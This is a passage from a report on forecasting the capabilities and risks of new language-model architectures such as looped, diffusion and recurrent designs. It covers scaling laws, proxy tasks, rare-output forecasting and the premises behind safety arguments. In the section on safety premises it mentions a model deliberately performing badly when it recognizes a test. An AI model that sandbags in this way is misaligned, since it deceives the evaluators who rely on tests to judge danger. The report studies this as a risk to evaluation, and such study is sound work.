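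Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed such effects because it did not tune each design separately. When they trained the model with the smaller change using the standard transformer's settings, the improvement in its exponent disappeared. Equal exponents are therefore hard for forecasters to interpret, because the designs may scale alike or the researchers may have tuned the new one badly. A comparison can also favour a new design if its inventors tune it more carefully than the transformer.

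### Looped models under equal budgets

Whether looping improves a model depends on what the researchers hold equal, because a looped model stores fewer weights than an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held training compute and the number of layers run per token equal across 116 training runs, and let the looped models have fewer weights. They fitted a law in which the effective number of weights is

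N_once + r^φ · N_rec,

where N_once counts the weights that the model uses once, N_rec those inside the loop, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, another pass would be worth as much as new layers, and if it were 0, another pass would be worth nothing. The fitted value was 0.46. Four passes therefore make the looped weights worth about 1.9 times their number, at four times the cost. A looped model of 410 million weights with four passes did as well as an ordinary one of 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary one of a billion.

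The value of φ also depends on how the model is trained and designed. A common shortcut that trains only the last few passes lowered it to 0.38, and extra channels to carry information between passes raised it to 0.65. Two looped transformers can therefore benefit from looping by quite different amounts.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a more even comparison, because engineers can add stored weights without adding much computation per token. *SMELT* (2026) matched looped and unlooped models on computation per token, stored weights and the memory that attention needs for earlier tokens, at sizes up to 54 billion weights. The looped design, which ran the middle half of its layers twice, performed better. Its exponent was 0.250, against 0.237 for the unlooped design. It saved 6.8% to 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ operations, depending on how many experts it left idle, and 14.7% to 18% at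 10²¹. The extrapolated saving at 10²² was around 20%, but the uncertainty interval for the models that left most experts idle was 0% to 51%.

The reason for this success is still unclear. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (Lee, Biloki and colleagues, 2026) also found that looping hurt ordinary transformers, but that looped mixture-of-experts models did better than an ordinary unlooped transformer. The paper attributes this to the second pass using different experts from the first. In most layers of its model, 25% to 53% of tokens went to entirely different experts on the second pass. But *SMELT* found that the experts overlapped substantially between passes, and that the second pass mostly amplified the first. The models differ in size and in how they choose experts, so each account could be right for the models it was tested on. A forecaster could not yet rely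 on either to predict how looping will affect another design.

Other studies hold different things equal. *Parcae* (2026) fixed the number of stored weights and found that the best number of loops and the best amount of text both grow with compute as power laws. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that a looped model with 1.3 billion weights in total matched the reasoning of an unlooped one with 2.9 billion, though it needed more computation when answering. Chen and colleagues found that on fresh text the best number of passes through the loop stayed between one and two at every compute budget. When they trained models ten times over on the same 100 million tokens, it rose from about 1.4 to 6.7 as compute grew. A developer running short of new text might therefore gain much more from looping than most of these experiments suggest.

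### Diffusion and recurrent models

Diffusion models were thought to need about 16 times as much training compute as ordinary language models. To check this, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The usual score for diffusion models, which is only an upper bound on their loss, gave a gap of 17.8 times at 10²⁰ operations. Scoring the same trained models by the exact loss for the order in which they fill in text reduced the gap to 12.8 times. The gap was 7.8 times for models that write in blocks of 32 tokens and have separate parts for reading and writing, and 3.0 times when the blocks were four tokens long.

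The exponents in this study were close together. The table compares them with those from two other studies. The last column shows the compute-equivalent gain calculated from the formula, assuming that the two designs in each row have the same irreducible loss.

| Designs compared | Study | Exponents | Gain multiplied by, per tenfold rise in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and modern transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.067 and 0.093 | 1.90 |
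| Older and modern transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.089 and 0.093 | 1.10 |
| Standard transformer and full-text diffusion model | Wang and colleagues | 0.0618 and 0.0659 | 1.15 |
| Unlooped and looped mixture-of-experts model | *SMELT* | 0.237 and 0.250 | 1.13 |

Exponents from different rows are not comparable, partly because Wang and colleagues fitted their curves without an irreducible loss. Within a row, only the LSTM's exponent differs greatly from the one it is compared with. The full-text diffusion model is 12.8 times behind, and the gap shrinks by a factor of only 1.15 with each tenfold rise. Closing it would take well over a dozen more tenfold rises, so for practical purposes the gap is constant. The older view works fairly well here, and a forecaster could shift the transformer's curve. But the right shift could be anything from 3 to 12.8 times, depending on details that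 the label "diffusion" doesn't specify.

Architectures labelled "recurrent" can also scale differently from one another. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion weights. The xLSTM models consistently had a lower loss for the same compute. A forecaster who expected xLSTM to scale like the old LSTM would have wrongly predicted a higher loss than the transformers'.

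### Tests on small synthetic tasks

Some researchers try to predict how a design will scale without training language models. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, built six artificial tasks that a model can be trained on in minutes. In one, the model sees pairs of tokens and must later recall the partner of each. In others, it must copy selected tokens while ignoring noise, or compress a sequence into a single token and restore it. They tested 21 tiny architectures of two blocks each, then trained over 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion weights to check whether the task scores predicted how the designs scaled.

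The tasks predicted the larger models' performance to a useful degree. Among successive versions of Hyena, a design based on convolutions (which combine neighbouring tokens by a learned pattern), those that scored higher on the tasks had lower loss in the larger models at every budget. Designs that mixed different kinds of layer did best on the tasks and scaled best. The correlation was noisier across different classes of architecture, and the memorization task separated the designs too little to predict anything. The ranking of the large models also depended on the form of the text. When Poli and colleagues had models read single bytes instead of word pieces, attention-based transformers did clearly worse than the alternatives.

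This is a significant weakness for forecasting, because the method worked less well across architecture classes, where forecasters lack precedents, than for choosing between close relatives. Researchers nonetheless use the tasks more broadly. *HyperMLP* (2026), for example, relies on them as a proxy for behaviour at large scale.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that recall and copying tasks reveal little about an architecture because small models solve them easily. He designed five harder tasks. In one, a model must follow a chain of links for several steps without writing anything down, and another measures how many facts a model can store per weight. After he gave all the designs the same extra component for mixing neighbouring tokens, recurrent and other linear-time models stored about 40% more knowledge than transformers, while transformers could follow chains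 two to four times as long. This contrast is more useful to an evaluator than a single loss value, because it suggests that a linear-time model might be stronger where a dangerous capability depends on stored facts and weaker where it depends on many steps of unwritten reasoning.

Allen-Zhu compared these results with those from models of 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of real text. Several patterns matched, including linear-time models' weakness at retrieving information. But changing only the random starting point moved some benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, and every model failed to combine even two simple facts, so real-text benchmarks could not have confirmed the difference in reasoning at that size. Allen-Zhu reports that early results from models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on one to two trillion tokens, agree closely with the patterns in the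 small tasks.

*CogScale* (2026) proposes 14 synthetic tasks for screening designs before scaling them, on the grounds that it is futile to scale a design that cannot solve basic problems or approach a standard transformer's performance on them. This is a sensible way to save compute, but failing the screen would be much weaker as evidence that a design is safe, because a design that fails at a tiny size could still improve faster than a transformer as it grows.

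### What a ladder of small runs can supply

A developer planning a large model of a new design can train a series of small models of that design, tune them properly, and fit a coefficient and exponent specific to it, rather than rely on another architecture's curve. It can then test the fit by predicting a larger model's results before training it.

Tests of such forecasts beyond the fitted compute have gone well so far. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between diffusion and ordinary models persisted at three times their largest fitted budget. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 7.4 billion weights at eight times their largest fitted budget, and its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. Schwethelm and colleagues found that a looped model trailed an ordinary one by 0.061 in loss at about twenty times their largest fitted budget, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 that they had measured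 at smaller budgets. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) checked their laws on diffusion models of 3 and 10 billion weights, with up to fifty times the fitted compute, and the losses closely followed the prediction. Tests like these are better evidence about a new design's loss than any resemblance it has to older models.

But a large commercial run may use 10²⁵ operations, which is 100,000 times the top of a ladder that ends at 10²⁰. Suppose a new design equals the transformer at 10²⁰, the transformer's exponent is 0.05, and the new design's is between 0.055 and 0.065. By the formula above, the new design's gain when the transformer uses 10²⁵ operations could be about 3 to 14 times. A developer that measured the gain at 10²³ instead would have to extrapolate over only a hundredfold increase in compute, and the gain could grow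 by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.9 over that range.

A ladder can reveal a late advantage if the new design's loss is already falling faster, even while it trails at every size tested, but not an advantage that begins only above the largest of those sizes. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a similar case when they compared two rules that developers have used to divide compute between model size and training text. The older rule, from 2020, puts most of any extra compute into a larger model, while the newer one, from 2022, divides it equally between the two. As compute rises, the difference in efficiency between the rules shrinks across the range in which researchers had tested the older one, then grows. Small runs in that range would have suggested that the choice of rule mattered less as compute rose.

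A ladder fitted to loss also doesn't show which abilities the large model will have. In the *SMELT* experiments, looped models scored higher on benchmarks than unlooped models with the same loss would have, so a forecast that predicted loss from compute, and then scores from the relation found in unlooped models, would have been too low. A developer can include tests of specific abilities in the ladder, but small models may all fail them. It can also add a larger rung before each major increase in compute and forecast again. Outside evaluators can rarely afford such runs, so they would have to ask the developer for the results and for details of how carefully it tuned each design.

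## Predicting one capability from small models or limited tests

A developer can forecast a large model's loss from a well-tuned series of smaller models, but an evaluator needs to know whether the large model could, for example, break into a company's network. This requires predicting loss from training compute, and then predicting success at a particular task from loss. Experiments that train different architectures side by side mostly test the first step. The second is harder because loss is only an average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model whose average performance improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically in rare cases that matter for safety. A small change in the average can also accompany a large change in one rare ability.

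### From loss to success at a task

Among similar transformers, loss predicts ability well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) studied abilities against loss instead of model size. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers of different sizes with the same loss perform about equally well on a task. A forecaster can therefore fit one curve from loss to task score and use it to predict a larger transformer's score from its loss.

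A curve that predicts task accuracy from loss may not fit a new architecture. In the comparison by Tay and colleagues, an MLP-Mixer and a transformer had the same loss but very different scores for language understanding. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict task accuracy and compared it with logistic scaling laws, which fit a separate S-shaped curve for each task. The tests included model families that the forecasting methods had not seen, some of which were not transformers. The network predicted accuracy much better, even though the comparison assumed a perfect forecast of loss, which favoured the logistic laws. Average loss therefore seems to leave out information that would help with unfamiliar designs. However, the experiment used ordinary benchmarks, which provide far more results to learn from than a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown.

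### Why an ability can appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then improve suddenly. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the suddenness to the researchers' choice of metric. They argued that exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, while the probability a model assigns to the correct answer would rise smoothly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) accepts this explanation in its review of earlier work. But Snell and colleagues saw abrupt improvements on two benchmarks even when they scored models by probability.

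Researchers have since proposed other explanations. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pointed out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump when researchers test only five models across a vast range of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that emergence largely vanished once they adjusted for how much each model had trained on the type of task in the test.

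Evaluators can see sudden changes in capability even if every underlying skill improves smoothly, because an attack either works or fails. In an invented example, an attack has twenty steps and fails if any step fails, and each tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step. The attack's success rate is then the per-step success rate raised to the twentieth power.

| Training compute | Success at each step | Success at all twenty steps |
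|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

If an evaluator gave each model fifty such attacks, the smallest would probably never succeed and the next would probably succeed at most once or twice. The other three would succeed about 6, 18 and 30 times. A curve fitted only to the first two results would be nearly flat, even though the error rate per step halves from each model to the next.

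The evaluator could get an earlier warning by measuring each step separately or by sampling many attempts. The smallest model in the table would succeed about once in 27,000 tries. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2024) sampled enough attempts to measure success rates this small. They predicted the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion weights to within 0.05% before training it. They also found that some abilities grew at an accelerating rate that the standard formula could not fit.

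The table assumes that steps are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake, which a new architecture could change.

### Fine-tuning small models to see further ahead

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, a forecaster has no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues created one by fine-tuning models on examples of the task. Fine-tuning can make a small model succeed where prompting alone would fail, and more examples make the ability appear in weaker models. By measuring how much earlier the ability appears with fine-tuning, researchers can estimate when it will appear without it.

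They describe the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing and A is how quickly the score rises after the ability appears. E is the loss at which it appears. Since a lower loss means a stronger model, the score stays at B until L falls below E. Fine-tuning on D examples raises E, and they fit the shift with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

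where k, α and C are constants. They fine-tune small models on several amounts of data, fit all the constants together, and then extend the formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a model will start to succeed through prompting alone.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on copies of the OpenLLaMA models saved at intervals during training. They fitted the formula to models of 3 billion weights and checked it against models of 7 and 13 billion. The four tests covered academic subjects (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and grammar (CoLA). Each main forecast came within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability actually appeared, a difference equivalent to giving the correct tokens about 10% more probability.

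To find out how early the method works, Snell and colleagues removed the strongest of the small models from the fit and tried again. They could predict the ability from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. Training compute has recently grown fourfold a year, so the best of these results would give roughly a year's warning. The researchers consider this far short of the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to appear.

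They also tested the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that the Llama 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that the first real successes would come at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. But fine-tuning did shift the point at which the ability appeared on APPS, as it had on the easier tests.

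All of these models were transformers that differed mainly in size and amount of training text. Snell and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know whether state-space models, for example, have the same abilities as transformers at the same loss. A forecaster should therefore fit the formula to small models of the new design rather than carry over a value of E from transformers. The method would then need only the weaker assumption that the design behaves consistently as it grows, but nobody has tested this assumption on other architectures as Snell and colleagues did on OpenLLaMA.

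Loss must also be comparable across all the models in the fit. When Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series trained on different text, they had to measure the loss of both on a third body of text. Diffusion models are also hard to include because their usual score is only an upper bound on loss.

To predict a dangerous ability by fine-tuning, a forecaster needs training examples of that ability or something close to it, and these may be hazardous to collect. Snell and colleagues also suspect that the method works less well for agents, which must combine many skills. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability that was already there, and the answer could differ between designs.

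### Placing model families on shared axes

Observational scaling laws use existing models instead of training new ones. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. A family is a series, such as Llama 2, that its developer trained in the same way at several sizes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a general average, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, one emphasizing reasoning and the other programming, brought this to about 97%.

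A model's position on these three axes is its capability vector, S. Ruan and colleagues proposed that

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

and

score on a new task = σ(β · S + α),

where C is training compute and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constants θ_f and ν_f belong to the family, f, while β and α are the same for every family. In other words, families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general capabilities, but any two models with the same capabilities should score alike on the new task.

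For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The forecasts were accurate on four tasks from the emergence debate, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and much better than forecasts based on compute alone. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from much weaker models, using a forecast that weighted programming skill heavily.

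"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted formulas in May 2024, and they were tested that September on 20 newer models. The forecasts were mostly reasonable, though those for mathematics without a written chain of thought were somewhat off. The original 21 model families were all transformers, and only one of the newer models, Jamba, was a hybrid of transformer and Mamba layers, so the test provides very little evidence about unfamiliar architectures.

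To use the law for a new design, a forecaster would have to train at least two small models, run the benchmarks, and estimate θ_f and ν_f. These estimates would account for a design that uses compute more or less efficiently, but not for a change in how general capabilities translate into a dangerous one. For example, a model with a small fixed-size state might write short programs well but lose track of a long attack, so a forecast based on its programming skill would overestimate its ability to carry out the attack. The law would underestimate the danger from a design that was unusually good at long tasks, which is a worse error for safety.

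Later studies support the shared axes but raise doubts about what the axes measure. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. The best method predicted a model's position on the general axis from its release date, then its benchmark scores from that position. Its typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12 or 13 for methods that predicted scores directly from compute or release date. Replacing the general axis with ratings from people who compared models' answers raised the error to between 9 and 10 points.

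Pimpale and colleagues then used these ratings to forecast agents' results for January 2026. For Cybench, a set of security challenges, they predicted 55% with a simple harness and 66% with the best public ones. These forecasts are easy to produce because they require no information about architecture, but they assume that new designs will continue the trend of earlier leading models. The researchers also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had left out recent gains from using more computation at run time.

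Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main axis is largely a proxy for model size, and that the method overfits the benchmarks used to fit it. His alternative lets size influence a set of capabilities and allows for measurement error in the scores, and it predicted unseen benchmarks more accurately. If he is right, looped models could be hard to place, because they do more computation than is usual for their parameter count. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a scaling law may lose accuracy if it ignores systematic differences between model families.

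### Rare outputs at the scale of real use

An evaluator may send a finished model 1,000 harmful requests and see no harmful answer, but after release people may send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for using the small test to forecast what happens at the larger scale. The method measures each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that doesn't elicit the behaviour in a hundred tries may still elicit it once in ten thousand, and much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

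The method turns each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. It then assumes one of the tail shapes that extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, allows. Under this assumption, the top scores lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b,

where ψₙ is the score that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n.

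Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the second probability is two thirds that of the first (−4 instead of −6). If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm by two thirds again. The worst of 10,000 requests would have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

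Jones and colleagues tested this on four Anthropic models, using requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with the highest probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

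The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, though many of the probabilities were minute. Jones and colleagues note that a forecast based on only ten scores depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the test. They also found that small probabilities can add up. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, at least one will succeed about 63% of the time.

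This approach is attractive for an unusual design because it needs no earlier model and no judgement about which models the new one resembles. Extreme-value theory concerns samples in general, and the formula has no terms for attention or layers. But evaluators need the finished model, so the method cannot help a developer decide whether to train it. It also forecasts how often a model will produce something it can already produce, not what a larger version will learn to do.

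Architecture can still affect the measurement. Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes a single forward pass in a model that writes from left to right. The exact probability is harder to calculate for many diffusion models, so evaluators might have to sample answers repeatedly and count the harmful ones. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on one Claude model and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

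The test requests must also come from the same distribution as the real ones. Attackers adapt to a model, and people may use an unfamiliar design in ways that no test set covered.

### What a failed test proves

If a finished model breaks into a realistic test network, evaluators know it can do at least that, whatever its architecture. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish such lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. A model that fails today may succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more training.

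Some uncertainty remains even when elicitation is perfect. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Weak elicitation can cause much larger errors. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. With a harness from Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Pimpale and colleagues found a similar gap in software engineering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with their simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. The gap on Cybench was much smaller, but they thought this was probably because fewer people had worked on it, so a small gap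 can reflect a lack of effort.

These gaps appeared in widely used models that many engineers knew how to work with. Researchers seem to have published little about elicitation for looped, recurrent or diffusion models, but there is good reason to expect methods developed for transformers to miss some of these models' abilities.

The order of a prompt may matter more for a model with a fixed-size state than for a transformer. Asking such a model to find a password before showing it a long system log, rather than afterwards, tells it what to keep. A transformer can look back at the whole log either way, so an evaluator used to transformers may never try putting the question first.

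Evaluation tools can cause similar problems. When a conversation grows too long, the harness that Pimpale and colleagues built deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions. This suits a model that works from whatever text remains. A model like Zhang's has a running state that already includes information from the deleted messages, so the harness would have to either keep that state or rebuild it from the shorter text. An evaluator who handled this badly could mistake the resulting errors for a lack of ability.

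Training recipes may not carry over to a new architecture either. One of Chen and colleagues' designs needed its own settings in initial training. Fine-tuning, which evaluators rely on to uncover abilities that prompts miss, could be just as sensitive to the architecture.

New designs may also have settings that evaluators are not used to changing, such as the number of loops or the number of times a diffusion model refines its text. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends asking what improved when extra computation at run time raises a score, since the cause could be more varied attempts, deeper reasoning, better checking of answers or better allocation of effort. For a looped model, evaluators could compare extra loops with extra attempts using the same amount of compute. They could also plot scores against the time spent on elicitation, because a failure is weak evidence of safety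 if scores are still rising when the time runs out.

### The premises behind a safety argument

Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises that safety arguments based on testing often need. One is that a model probably cannot cause harm with an ability it does not show in tests. The other is that evaluators will observe precursors, easier abilities that serve as warning signs, before a model develops the dangerous ones.

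*Declare and Justify* (2024) breaks the premise about failed tests into further assumptions. Evaluators must have considered every important way the model could cause harm, elicited its capabilities adequately, and used valid proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. A proxy supports a claim of safety only if a model that fails it would also fail the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests checking how well proxies predict performance on related tasks, for example by requiring them to explain at least 25% of the variation. That would be a low standard for supporting a claim of safety, since up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

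A new architecture can make a good proxy invalid. Suppose evaluators ask models to write out a plan for an attack. An ordinary transformer may need to write down intermediate steps to carry out a long plan, so a poor written plan is some evidence that it would fail. A model with more room for latent reasoning might write poor plans and still carry out long plans well. To rely on the old proxy, evaluators would need a reason to think that the new model also has to write its plans down.

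Barnett and Thiergart consider the premise easier to defend for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out abilities, and they may have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose much of this advantage if anyone can download the weights. Attackers will at first have little experience with an unfamiliar design, but they will learn after release, so evaluators should repeat tests the model failed as methods improve. For a model acting on its own, evaluators need to know the limit of what it can do, and it might deliberately perform badly when it recognizes a test.

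Whether an easier ability will appear before a harder one in a new architecture depends on why it came first in earlier models. Sometimes the easier ability is part of the harder one. A model that cannot use a stolen password will fail at an attack that relies on one, whatever its architecture, unless it finds another route. In other cases the order is only a pattern in past models. Earlier models may have won hacking contests long before they could run a full operation, but a new design with better memory might improve more at long operations than at contests.

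Even if the order holds, the warning may come too late. Suppose a company treats 12% success on the twenty-step attack as its warning sign and 60% as dangerous. In the table above, a model needs 100 times as much compute to go from 12% to 60%. If a new design halved its errors with every fourfold increase in compute instead of every tenfold, it would need only 16 times as much. If compute grew fourfold a year, the company would have two years of warning instead of more than three. Barnett and Thiergart also describe cases with no warning, in which a common cause produces the precursor and the dangerous ability together. A change of architecture that removed one weakness behind many failures could be such a cause.

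### Declaring and justifying assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to independent experts. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers. For forecasts, these assumptions would include that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous capability, that there is enough compute between the warning and the danger, and that the developer is tracking every change that could increase capabilities, including changes in architecture. Development would stop if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify its assumptions.

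The European Code already asks companies to state the assumptions behind their estimates of when a model will reach a higher risk tier. Under Barnett and Thiergart's much stricter proposal, a poor justification would be enough to stop development. They also believe that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions on their list, especially for models acting on their own. If regulators applied the rule literally, it could stop most frontier development, including work on ordinary transformers. Some people would welcome that result, but the rule would then do little to distinguish unusually uncertain designs from familiar ones.

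A requirement to declare assumptions would still be useful without the automatic stop. A developer planning a looped model might report that it had measured loss on small looped models, but had taken its prompts, its warning signs and the curve it used to predict hacking success from loss from work on transformers. An outside expert could then ask the developer to check the curve on a few small looped models and to try elicitation again with more loops. If the developer reported only the final forecast, the expert would not know which parts had never been tested on the new design.

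## How past forecasts fared when methods changed

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that developers will keep improving models at the same rate, even if their methods change. Methods changed substantially on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. This changed training and the amount of computation used for each answer more than it changed architecture, so it is an imperfect precedent for a new design. But it is unusually well documented, and two years later forecasters can compare the old trends with what happened.

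### The break in Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to a controlled comparison. V3, an ordinary language model released in December 2024, scores 133.1. R1, a reasoning model built on the same base network and released a month later, scores 139.7. The architecture was the same, so the extra 6.6 points came from further training and longer answers. Other models gained less. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, for example, scored only one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

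Epoch AI fits one line to the non-reasoning models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. In September 2024, o1-mini was still within the first line's range. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December. The first line gives about 134 for that date, with a 90% interval that ends at about 139.

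Extending the older line to June 2026 gives about 144. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5, ahead of the line by almost three years of progress at the old rate. Most of this gap built up gradually. The reasoning models' line began about 5 points above the older line in September 2024, and the gap had grown to 18 by June 2026. A forecaster who noticed the initial jump but kept the old slope would still have predicted far too low a score.

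The size of the speed-up is uncertain. In an earlier analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speed-up of 1.85 times (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). Only 17 models had set records, and when the researchers resampled their data, a straight line did better about a fifth of the time on one of their two criteria. That analysis covered the fifteen months after o1-preview, so an evaluator forecasting the next model in early 2025 would have known much less about the new slope.

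The best-fitting date for the bend was April 2024, and its interval ended in August, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the fitting method may explain the early date. The method required the two parts of the line to meet, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the line had to bend early to reach the later scores. In the newer analysis, the two separate lines cross in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, even though one of them is fitted only to reasoning models.

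Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting with a one-off jump and rising two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison could have missed a real change in trend.

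The three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. A forecaster would therefore need to ask whether the same training could produce a given dangerous capability. Software can check whether an exploit works, but it can't as easily check whether a plan for growing a virus would work in a laboratory.

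### METR's task lengths

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes to finish the task. To estimate the horizon, METR has people and models attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November 2025.

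In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on which models the trend includes and, to a lesser extent, on the task set, which METR had enlarged from 170 tasks to 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
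| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Projected a year forward from Opus 4.5, the three rates for the new tasks give task lengths of about 19, 37 and over 90 hours. According to METR's November 2026 update, as summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the rate since 2019 was too slow and the rate since 2024 was too fast. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks again and the interval around its estimate for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

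Ajeya Cotra made both errors within two months. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised it slightly in case progress had sped up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure is well above her first median and well below her second guess. At the reported rate, the horizon would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December.

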